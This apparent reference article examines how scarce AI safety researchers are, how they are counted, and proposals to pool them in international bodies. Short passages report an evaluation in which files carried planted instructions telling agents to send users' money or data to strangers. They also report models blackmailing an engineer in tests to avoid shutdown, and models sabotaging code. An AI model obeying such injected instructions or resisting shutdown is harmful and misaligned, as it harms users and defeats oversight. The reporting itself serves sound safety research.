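# The shortage of AI safety researchers and proposals to pool them in international institutions

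## What it means to pool AI safety expertise

AI safety research is technical work on finding, measuring and reducing the dangers of advanced AI systems. Those dangers range from a chatbot that helps a fraudster write phishing emails to a future system that its makers cannot control. The people who can do this work are spread across companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes. Several proposals would bring some of them together, along with money and computing power, in an institution run jointly by multiple countries. European states gathered their particle physicists in a similar way after the Second World War at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva.

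In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote that if several parties combine their resources, including safety talent, "which is currently very scarce in the AI community", then one or more of a set of aims "could potentially be pursued more quickly and effectively" than under the status quo. The sentence mentions safety talent only in a parenthesis, with no count of the people or estimate of the time saved. It comes from their discussion of a Frontier AI Collaborative, an imagined partnership of governments and companies that would bring advanced AI to societies that the market serves badly. They also outlined a laboratory for safety research, but worried that the experts might do more good where they already are, a concern they did not raise about the Collaborative.

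The eleven authors included political scientists and computer scientists at universities, and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that such a laboratory would have to recruit from. They discussed early versions at seminars in September 2022 and June 2023. Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind announced the finished paper in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release.

### What safety researchers do

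Ho and colleagues defined safety research as work on measures that reduce the risks of misuse and accidents. Their definition includes studying a system's dangerous traits, training them out or controlling them, and working out how to release a system safely.

Much of this is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and what it will do. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that government institutes from several countries ran on two AI agents, models that can operate software tools as well as produce text. One part had 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly criminal requests that a safe agent would refuse. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a planted instruction to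 send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The agent failed these tasks if it carried out any part of the planted instruction or refused the innocent request. Two other models marked the results, and human annotators marked them separately to check how reliable those models were. The tools were simulated, which made the test harmless but less realistic.

Interpretability researchers look inside a model. A model calculates with long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a method called Natural Language Autoencoders that turns these numbers into readable text, so researchers can see some of the reasoning behind an output. The Jerusalem Post reported that the company had used the method in safety assessments of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, including audits before release.

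In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to eliminate this behaviour through alignment training. The researchers settled on training examples that deliberately did not resemble the blackmail test. In these examples, the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight. According to Anthropic's summary, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that evaluation. This is a strong result on one test, but it does not show what the same models do in situations that nobody has thought to test.

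Safety research and capabilities research have different aims but use largely the same tools. Capabilities researchers try to make a model write better programs, while safety researchers study whether it will write programs for a thief or sabotage the ones it writes, and how to stop it. Training the model not to blackmail people required engineers who can train a large model, the compute (computing power) to do it, and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). "Safety expertise" therefore has to include this engineering skill, and anyone who has it could also work on making models more powerful.

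Some safety research depends much less on access to frontier models, those at or near the best general capability of the day. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit, wants to define precisely what "safe" means and then invent mechanisms with guarantees that can be analysed before anyone uses the system, as cryptographers did for secrecy. Its founders argue that testing finds failures but cannot show that an important class of failure is absent. A shared body for this work could begin with offices and whiteboards, while one for interpretability or alignment training could not get far without frontier models.

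### The four institutions in the 2023 paper

Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions, and only some of them would pool researchers in any strong sense.

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what is scientifically known about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. It would be modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors assess other people's research. Ho and colleagues thought this would be difficult because the panel's latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and advanced AI had no comparable literature.

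An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help governments implement them, and perhaps check that governments comply. The International Civil Aviation Organization does something similar for air travel. In October 2026, around 400 scientists called for a body of this kind, which would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

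The Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI and spread access to it. It most closely resembles Gavi, the alliance that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. A more speculative suggestion is that membership could be a reward for countries that accept stricter rules on AI.

An AI Safety Project would be a research collaboration on the scale of CERN or ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would recruit leading experts and give them compute, engineers and access to AI companies' models, so they could work together on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. Ho (2023) added in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a post accompanying the paper, that someone would have to decide which parts of safety research suit a collaboration and which the companies do better on their own.

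The main purpose of the Safety Project is to pool expertise. Pooling is only one part of the Collaborative, so it is slightly odd that the sentence about scarce talent appears in the discussion of the Collaborative. But the paper does not separate the two sharply. It expects a Collaborative to do safety research anyway, and suggests that with more resources it could grow into a Safety Project. It is therefore fair to extend the claim about pooling to a safety laboratory, although the paper does not do so itself. The paper says it "remains to be seen" whether such a laboratory would be the most effective way to make technical progress on safety.

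### Two meanings of "development"

Ho and colleagues hoped to reach international development goals faster. Private companies may build systems that handle a society's languages poorly, charge more than people there can afford, or restrict access so tightly that local programmers cannot build anything useful with them. A Collaborative could pay for better-suited systems, set fairer prices and fund the training and infrastructure that people need to use them. Ho and colleagues had doubts even about this, because they saw the obstacles to development as much more fundamental than a lack of access to AI.

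Later proposals use "pooling" to mean building frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" combine their compute, data and researchers to train competitive models, so that they don't depend on the United States or China. Bridge powers are countries with real AI talent and compute, but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. A shorter version of the argument, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book, and using the model to printing copies. Writing a book costs the same however many readers it has, so training is the part worth sharing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a related plan for the United States and its allies to pool funds for the giant computer clusters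 that frontier training requires.

The two meanings overlap a little. Ho and colleagues allowed that a Collaborative might develop systems as well as buy them, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both the 2023 paper and the *Blueprint*. But they lead to different institutions. A modest team can adapt an existing model to Kiswahili and check that it does not become more dangerous in that language. Training a frontier model takes a large team, and its safety staff would have a new powerful system to worry about in addition to those built elsewhere. Such a laboratory could fully achieve its goal of producing a competitive model without speeding up safety research anywhere.

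### Three degrees of pooling

The term "pooling" is just as broad. At its weakest, it means that researchers stay in their own organisations and share what they find. For example, in October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same three public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that their experts met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, so that members could see how far differences in method affected the results. This kind of pooling is cheap and can spare one team from repeating another's mistakes.

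Pooling expertise does not necessarily spread the ability to do the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used the published records of the network's three joint tests to identify what each institute did. In every test, the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks for the test of AI agents, translated material and analysed results, but the records show no case in which it ran a model. They show none for Canada's institute either, so national wealth cannot be the whole explanation. The records also do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Still, the study is a useful reminder that institutes in a "joint" test may not have equal roles. Robert Trager co-wrote both this study and the 2023 paper, which gives the study some authority.

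A stronger form is secondment, in which a researcher works temporarily for another organisation while keeping the original job. When the American and British institutes signed an agreement in April 2024, the US Department of Commerce promised "expert personnel exchanges". The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of the same agreement, says only that the institutes intend to "explore" them. Accounts of a May 2026 agreement between Britain and Australia differ in a similar way. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says it will "open the door to staff exchanges", while the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists shared information and joint research but does not mention exchanges. None of these texts gives a number of people or a date,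 so they show little more than that governments find the idea attractive.

The strongest form of pooling is to employ people in one institution with a shared budget and equipment. CERN is the usual example. Its member states pay for machines that none of them could afford alone, and each has one vote on its governing council. Chatham House, the London think tank, said in 2024 that no single global institution of this kind existed for research on safer AI.

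Real institutions mix these forms. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build CERN's largest accelerator, so even CERN drew much of its expertise from people employed elsewhere. Ho and colleagues suggested that researchers at AI companies could hold dual appointments in a Safety Project, which is closer to lending than to hiring.

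The degree of pooling matters because each form would have to save time in a different way. Sharing results reduces duplicated work and leaves every expert in place. A secondment moves skill to where it is needed, but the lender loses that skill in the meantime. A common employer can give its staff better equipment and closer colleagues, but it doesn't initially increase the total number of safety researchers unless it attracts people who would otherwise have done something else.

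### The status quo

The status quo that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 has since changed. At the time, neither Britain nor the United States had an AI safety institute; both governments announced theirs that November. By 2026 the international network had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members met in Seoul that year and completed their first joint guidance on how to evaluate AI, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Each institute keeps its own staff, and the number of separate employers is still growing. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, and four cities were soon competing to host it (Wählisch, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, 2026).

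Frontier companies, universities and non-profits also study AI safety alongside these government AI institutes. The companies train the most capable models and study their safety in-house, while the universities and non-profits mostly study models that others have built. These organisations work separately but also collaborate. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which reports cases of frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, has five authors from four organisations: Anthropic, a company called Theorem, the research training programme MATS and the UK AI Security Institute. A shared body would have to improve on the informal pooling that is already possible.

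## How many people work on AI safety, and where

Ho and colleagues called safety talent scarce in 2023. The year before, Stephen McAleese had estimated that there were about 300 technical AI safety researchers in the world. McAleese (2025) estimated that the number had doubled to about 600, with another 500 people in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. This update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, appeared in September 2025 on LessWrong, a forum popular with people in the field. The figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one.

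### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed every safety organisation he could find. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and the research it had produced, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" of how many people worked on safety there. The technical list includes university groups, non-profits, start-ups, AI companies and a couple of government bodies.

McAleese's post gives three different totals for technical researchers. The rows of the technical table add up to 629. Three of the organisations had closed or left technical research by 2025, and removing their 25 people leaves 604, which McAleese rounds to 600. The 645 printed under the table seems to date from before he deleted a duplicate entry. The non-technical total is 500 in the text and 489 in the table. These differences matter little, because the guesses in the individual rows could easily be off by more.

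The UK AI Security Institute is the largest organisation in the table, with 50 people. Anthropic has 40, METR (a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do) has 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research (which runs research hackathons) have 30 each. These five have 181 people, or 30% of the 604. The ten largest have a little under half. Of the 66 active organisations, 38 have five people or fewer, and several have only one. University groups have about 130 people in total.

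In this count, Anthropic has 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind has 30, and OpenAI has only 15. Together, the three best-known frontier companies employ 85, or 14% of the total. If the count is right, a shared body could recruit a large staff from the other 86% without taking anyone from these companies.

### How many people the count misses

The company figures are almost certainly too low. One LessWrong reader said Google DeepMind's safety team had over 40 people, and another was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were so low. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, partly by looking at the companies' published research. He accepted that many other staff might work on safety some of the time.

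A March 2026 newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), suggests a much bigger gap. It gives a self-described "rough estimate" of safety staffing at the leading companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

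The two counts for OpenAI, 15 and 200, must be measuring different things, because six months of hiring can't plausibly explain the increase. Mentat points out that Olson's tally doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety (policing what users do) and policy are different jobs. Some of the 200 probably wouldn't qualify as technical safety researchers under McAleese's criteria. The xAI figure does have some outside support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there.

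But McAleese also undercounted people outside the companies. The UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff, twice his figure. He put the American institute on the non-technical list, with 10 people, although it had helped to test Llama 3.1 in 2024. The Singaporean, Japanese and South Korean institutes appear on neither list. The only identifiably Chinese entry on the technical list is a group of ten at Peking University, but the Future of Life Institute describes safety work at Alibaba that involves both the Qwen model team and a separate security team.

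Given the omissions above, 900 technical researchers seems more likely than 600. One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years rose whenever he revised them, which could mean he was still discovering people who had been in the field for years. The reader argued that the true number might therefore be 50 to 100% higher than the current figure, or 900 to 1,200. The rise is weak evidence for this, however, because McAleese had also changed his model in a way that automatically raised the earlier estimates.

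The companies' share depends heavily on which of these corrections one accepts:

| Assumption | Frontier company staff | All technical staff | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's figures throughout | 85 | 604 | 14% |
| Olson's figure for the companies, McAleese's for everyone else | 373 | 892 | 42% |
| Olson's figure for the companies, double McAleese's for everyone else | 373 | 1,411 | 26% |

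The last two rows probably overstate the companies' share because they mix a broad definition of safety staff with a narrow one. Even so, most safety researchers work outside the frontier companies in all three cases. These estimates contradict the claim that a handful of companies employ most of the world's safety experts, although the companies employ many more of them than McAleese's table suggests.

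### The wider circle of people who do some safety research

A count of safety organisations leaves out academics who write a safety paper every year or two and otherwise work on something else. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives some idea of how many there are. It searched conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to check whether each match was really about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

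About 45% of the papers used only safety terms, and another 9% or so used terms from both lists. If the authors divide roughly as the papers do, about 9,000 to 11,000 people have co-written a paper on AI safety. That is more than ten times McAleese's technical headcount. The measure is very generous, since it counts a student who helped with one paper on tricking chatbots the same as someone who has spent a decade on AI safety.

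*Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, gives an estimate in between. It cites the careers charity 80,000 Hours as saying that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the large companies and universities. So the supply looks very small if one counts full-time specialists, but much less so if one counts people who could do useful safety work with some support. Ho and colleagues didn't say which group they meant. A shared body would be more likely to add to the total if it drew on the wider group.

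### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his data and found that the number of technical staff grew by 21% a year. At that rate, the number doubles about every 3.6 years.

The curve overstates the early years because McAleese assumed that every organisation had its present size from the day it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worldwide were then working on catastrophic risks from AI. The model gives about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. Because the early figures are inflated, true growth was probably faster than the curve's 21% a year. His two snapshots, 300 people in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply 26% a year, but he searched more widely the second time, which pushes that figure up.

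The estimates of non-technical staff are even less reliable. McAleese reports growth of about 30% a year, but his totals rose from 100 to 500 in three years, which would be about 70% a year. Much of that increase must come from finding organisations he had missed before.

A reliable count for 2026 doesn't seem to exist. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed everything she could find on hiring in the field over roughly the previous three years, and listed a trustworthy headcount among the things she wished somebody would publish. She did find that between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish AI safety research fellowships (training programmes for new researchers) in 2026. That is three or four times McAleese's count of the technical workforce. If a quarter of them stayed in full-time technical work, they would nearly double his count in a year.

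Nobody knows how many trainees will stay in the field. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but Zurek suspects that less prestigious, shorter or remote programmes do worse. The 21% figure may therefore already be out of date, or many trained people may be failing to find jobs.

Publications have grown much faster than headcount. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers at major AI conferences, found 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. Over those five years, their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. A workforce growing by a fifth or a quarter a year is unlikely to have produced eight times as many papers in two years, unless many of them came from people outside the organisations on McAleese's list. Some researchers may also have started calling their work "safety" once it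 became fashionable, although the study found that safety research "became more committed as it grew".

### Comparison with capabilities research

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of safety papers accepted at these conferences rose 38-fold from a tiny base, while the total number of accepted papers roughly tripled.

Published research is a poor guide to what happens inside the frontier companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke 2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, roughly the opposite of the two companies' reputations. Commenters quickly found reasons to doubt this result. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site that the analysis didn't cover, and all three companies leave most of their work on making language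 models more capable unpublished. The safety share of published research can therefore change a lot even if nobody changes jobs.

Staff numbers are no easier to compare. Capabilities teams may well be growing faster than safety teams, but the figures below can't establish it. A reader of McAleese's post suggested that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, based partly on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025. The Information reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people and OpenAI from 375 to 770. But those totals include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. Epoch AI, a research group that studied the companies' job advertisements, found that recent growth was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI, and people in those roles aren't building the next model either. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*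 notes that existing measures of the wider workforce often group together AI jobs that need very different skills.

### Where safety researchers live

McAleese's table doesn't list locations. A reader of Zurek's review complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, particularly Britain, and that the few open to applicants from the rest of the world are mostly technical. What is known about the largest employers fits this pattern, since the UK institute, Anthropic, METR and Google DeepMind are all based in London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

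For AI talent in general, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* found in September 2026 that the United States and China were extending their lead in producing and attracting top people, while Europe was faltering. If safety researchers were distributed the same way, China would have a great many. McAleese's count of ten at Peking University is more likely to mean that an English-language search for self-described safety organisations misses most of the work there than that Chinese researchers neglect the subject. The part of the field that these sources cover is plausibly concentrated in America and Britain, but nobody has counted safety researchers worldwide.

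Non-technical staff are tied to particular cities by their work. Zurek observes that people who work on American policy usually have to spend time in Washington, and those who work on EU policy in Brussels, and that some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance. The largest employer on McAleese's non-technical list is the European AI Office, with 50 people. A shared body would find it harder to relocate such staff than researchers who work on computers.

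### Seniority and access to models

The evidence for a shortage is stronger for experienced researchers, though it comes from interviews rather than counts. Zurek found strong programmes for bringing in young technical researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. Research managers seem especially hard to find. She draws on John Teichman of MATS's interviews with hiring managers, who said they looked for people who could contribute without much supervision because they had so few supervisors. With more than 2,000 fellows finishing in one year, newcomers don't seem scarce, but people who can lead a team of them do, and a new laboratory would need those leaders first.

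Access to frontier models is the most concentrated of all, because only the companies that own the most capable models can decide who may train them or inspect their internals. Most of the small groups on McAleese's list have neither the weights nor the compute to repeat the alignment training that Kutasov and colleagues did on Claude.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how AI companies divide up their compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is a small share of one company's research compute, but a university group of five people could probably do a great deal with it.

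A shared body could therefore hire hundreds of capable people from universities, non-profits and start-ups and still have few who had worked on training a frontier model. It would have to recruit people with that experience from the frontier AI companies, or persuade those companies to let its own staff learn there.

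## Why the supply grows slowly and gathers in a few organisations

A training programme can teach hundreds of newcomers in a year, but turning one of them into someone who can supervise others takes much longer. John Teichman of MATS Research heard versions of this complaint in late 2025, when he interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Zurek drew on these interviews when she wrote about the lack of supervisors.

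### Too few people to supervise newcomers

According to Teichman's interviewees, a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of their work suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore prefer recruits who need little supervision, and those people usually have years of experience already. Many promising juniors can't get the jobs that would give them that experience.

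The skill that employers most want, and find hardest to teach, is what they call research taste, the ability to spot a promising question, plan a project of sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Employers struggle to judge this in an interview, so they give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a respected colleague who has, than to credentials or even publications. Ordinary academic references are of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A good engineer who lives far from any safety organisation therefore has little chance of getting a useful reference.

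Employers use fellowships partly as long job interviews. Several thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Neither longer fellowships nor shorter trials would add supervisors, but either might help employers find newcomers who need less supervision.

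MATS divides researchers into "Iterators", who run experiments on an existing research agenda, "Connectors", who start new agendas, and "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Employers currently want mostly Iterators. But MATS told a reader who commented on its study that most organisations began with one Connector and that everyone else there is an Iterator. Training more Iterators can fill vacancies in existing teams, but a large new laboratory would need several Connectors at once.

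The study is limited because it summarises interview impressions, MATS chose whom to interview, and it ends with a request for donations to MATS. But its finding that employers can't absorb juniors is more believable because it is awkward for an organisation that trains them. The exceptions were some large, well-established organisations that had the capacity to take on more people. Internal bureaucratic limits on headcount stopped them, and more supervisors wouldn't have helped.

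### How fast supervisors can multiply

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this bottleneck clears slowly. Suppose that each senior researcher trains three juniors over four years, and that 30% of the juniors then become seniors. If no seniors leave, their number grows by a factor of 1 + (3 × 0.3) = 1.9 every four years, or about 17% a year. A hundred seniors would become 190 after four years and 361 after eight.

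The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Growth in four years | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three juniors each, 30% succeed, four years' training | 1.9-fold | 17% | 14 |
| As above, but a fifth of seniors leave after training their juniors | 1.7-fold | 14% | 17 |
| Five juniors each instead of three | 2.5-fold | 26% | 10 |
| 60% succeed instead of 30% | 2.8-fold | 29% | 9 |
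| Two years' training instead of four | 3.6-fold | 38% | 7 |

Nobody seems to have measured any of these inputs across the field, so the 17% is not a forecast. Its closeness to McAleese's estimate of 21% annual growth in technical staff is not evidence for either number. The table is more useful for comparing remedies. Halving the training time increases growth more than doubling the share of juniors who succeed does, if the shorter training is just as good.

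The same assumptions show how so many newcomers can end up without a place. If the field has 200 seniors, which is a pure guess, they would have room for 600 juniors at a time. Allowing for growth, there would be about 200 openings a year, or roughly one for every ten to twelve people finishing safety fellowships in 2026.

The calculation leaves out experienced people who move into safety from other fields. A professor who has run a machine learning group for ten years would have to learn the subject, but already knows how to supervise. Thousands of academics have co-written at least one safety paper, so recruiting such people may be the quickest way to get more senior researchers. Whether they move depends on their other options, and companies can offer them a lot.

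### METR's search for staff

METR has had trouble hiring even with high salaries. A Business Insider reporter visited its office in Berkeley, California, in July 2026. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the resulting article, METR had 35 staff and was advertising jobs at up to $503,000 a year. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, wanted a team many times larger. She said METR could raise the money but was limited by the supply of people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions METR could study, and wished the field had ten times as many people. At the 17% growth rate in the illustration, the field would take about 14 years to grow that much.

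METR's president, Chris Painter, made a similar complaint on the Bloomberg podcast *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence*. He said METR was having to turn down work because "we don't have the staff".

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June 2026, is more positive. It credits "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors with helping METR hire excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes. Both accounts can be true if METR has many applicants but few who meet its standards. Its hiring process can include a coding test, take-home tasks, several interviews and an in-person trial of about two days.

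METR's job advertisements show which people it finds hard to hire. METR (2026) offered an infrastructure engineer between $285,548 and $428,581 and required at least eight years' experience with cloud systems. Familiarity with AI safety was only a bonus. METR was competing for this engineer with technology companies that run large cloud systems, so a bigger supply of safety graduates wouldn't have helped much. For its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role, METR wanted someone who could evaluate other researchers' work and catch problems early. It offered $250,000 to $450,000 and was willing to pay exceptional candidates well above that range. Teichman's interviewees couldn't find experienced supervisors of this kind either.

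These are high salaries for a non-profit, and METR's *Careers* page describes them as "competitive with top AI labs". But Painter told Business Insider that METR's staff get no equity. A non-profit has no shares to give, and shares in a fast-growing AI company may earn an employee far more than a salary does. Barnes's statement that talent is the limit, and money is not, therefore needs some qualification, because METR can pay the salaries it advertises but can't match everything a rich company offers. If it could, it would probably attract more people from the companies, which would help METR without adding anyone to the field.

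### The pay gap between universities and companies

The best recent evidence on pay covers AI researchers in general. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publication records to US Census data on workers and their employers. Among scientists who publish, the top 1% in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001.

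Most people who leave a university get far less than that. According to a summary of *Attention (and Money) Is All You Need*, researchers who move permanently to industry earn 63% more than similar researchers who change jobs within academia. If the academic job paid $150,000, the industry job would pay about $245,000. METR advertises salaries above that, and a well-funded shared body could presumably match it too. It would have much more trouble matching the pay of the top 1%, who are probably also the people best able to lead a new laboratory.

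The increase in moves to industry came mainly from young researchers who joined large, old firms, defined as those with at least 1,000 employees and at least 20 years in business. Google fits this definition, but OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, do not. The study is therefore better evidence for how established technology companies gathered AI talent than for how newer frontier companies did. It also does not separate safety researchers from other researchers, and some safety researchers choose their employer because they think the work is important and may care less about pay.

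Researchers who moved to industry published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained many more patents. They may have done just as much research, but other people could read less of it. This hurts safety research, because a university group can't build on a method that a company keeps to itself.

### How many people leave the universities

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used data on 150,000 computer science researchers and found a major shift of AI talent to the top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of these firms more strongly than a move to a university. University safety groups also build their reputations through conference papers, so each paper they publish may help a company find someone to recruit.

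The standard count of AI professors leaving universities comes from a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin in the *Journal of Finance*. It found that 211 left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 left to found start-ups. That is only about 14 people a year, but a professor may train new researchers for decades, so the eventual loss is much larger.

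The newest figures on PhD graduates are less alarming. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey, which records the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada:

| First job | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 (77%) | 288 (65%) |
| Academia | 79 (22%) | 145 (33%) |
| Government | 3 (1%) | 9 (2%) |
| Total | 362 | 442 |

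The percentages leave out people who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations. With them included, industry's share in 2024 was 62.75%. Stanford HAI presents the figures as a challenge to the idea of a "brain drain" from academia, and they do show that the number of new PhDs hired by companies hardly grew between 2022 and 2024, while the number hired by universities almost doubled.

This is good news for universities, but the survey records only the first job after the PhD, and Akcigit and colleagues found that young researchers were driving the moves from academia to industry. Some of the 145 may have been on short academic contracts and could have joined a company since. Only nine went into government, too few to staff one medium-sized government AI institute, and most of them presumably didn't go to work on AI safety.

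Before ChatGPT, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind often let established academics keep a part-time university post so they could go on teaching. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) quotes a New York University academic named Bari, who says such arrangements have declined because companies now offer "millions of dollars for full-time commitment". Other professors told Fortune they had seen no change. If Bari is right, Ho and colleagues' suggestion that company researchers could hold dual appointments in a Safety Project will be harder to carry out, since the companies would have to give up some of the time they are paying so much for.

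### Compute and unreleased models

Companies attract researchers with resources as well as pay. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A researcher who wants to try an idea on a large model can do so more easily at a company, and so has a reason to join one even if the salary is the same.

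Companies also produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations University (UNU). UNU reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as training time and dataset size for some of their most resource-intensive systems. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to find out whether a model's dangerous behaviour came from its training data.

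Company staff also see new models first. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, point out that researchers at OpenAI use models months ahead of the public ones. They cite OpenAI's figure that the median researcher there has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Such tools could speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. Staff who use an unreleased model every day are also likely to notice its odd behaviour before outsiders can. An outside researcher who starts on release day may finish a study after the company has moved on to the next model.

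### Production work and the pull of colleagues

According to Teichman, technical safety staff at frontier companies are either researchers, who explore new ideas, or engineers, who build the successful ones into products. The engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Teichman wrote that this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs".

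People can probably learn some safety research outside the frontier companies. A university group can train an openly available model to refuse criminal requests, then measure whether its coding gets worse. But the group can't easily reproduce a company's internal software, the scale of its products or the competing demands of its other teams. People learn to deal with these by working there, so companies fill most of their safety engineering jobs from their own staff, who already know the systems. A fellow who has spent three months at a non-profit will struggle to get a job that an engineer at a frontier company can move into from another team.

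Teichman's interviewees suggested giving fellows shared computing clusters and large codebases to practise on. A shared body could provide these, and they would help fellows with skills such as finding their way around other people's code, but fellows wouldn't learn from them how a particular company's products behave.

Existing colleagues then attract new ones. An employer with many senior researchers can supervise more juniors and give more of the personal references that other employers rely on. In the earlier illustration, an organisation with 40 seniors has room for 120 juniors, while one with two has room for six. If both grow at the same rate, four years later the first has 76 seniors and the second has about four. The small organisation is also more fragile, since losing one senior at the start would halve the number of people it could train. Direct evidence of how much this matters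 in AI safety is hard to find, but the hiring practices that Teichman described would probably have this effect.

A new laboratory would have none of these advantages, so its first senior hires would be unusually valuable. They would determine how many other people it could train and who else would want to work there.

### The effect on outside oversight

If most of the people who understand a frontier model work for the company that made it, governments and the public have to take much of what the company says on trust. Publishing more information would not be enough because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues, many important details should remain confidential and need expert judgement to interpret. The paper recommends that independent auditors examine the private information and publish conclusions others can rely on, as auditors in other industries do.

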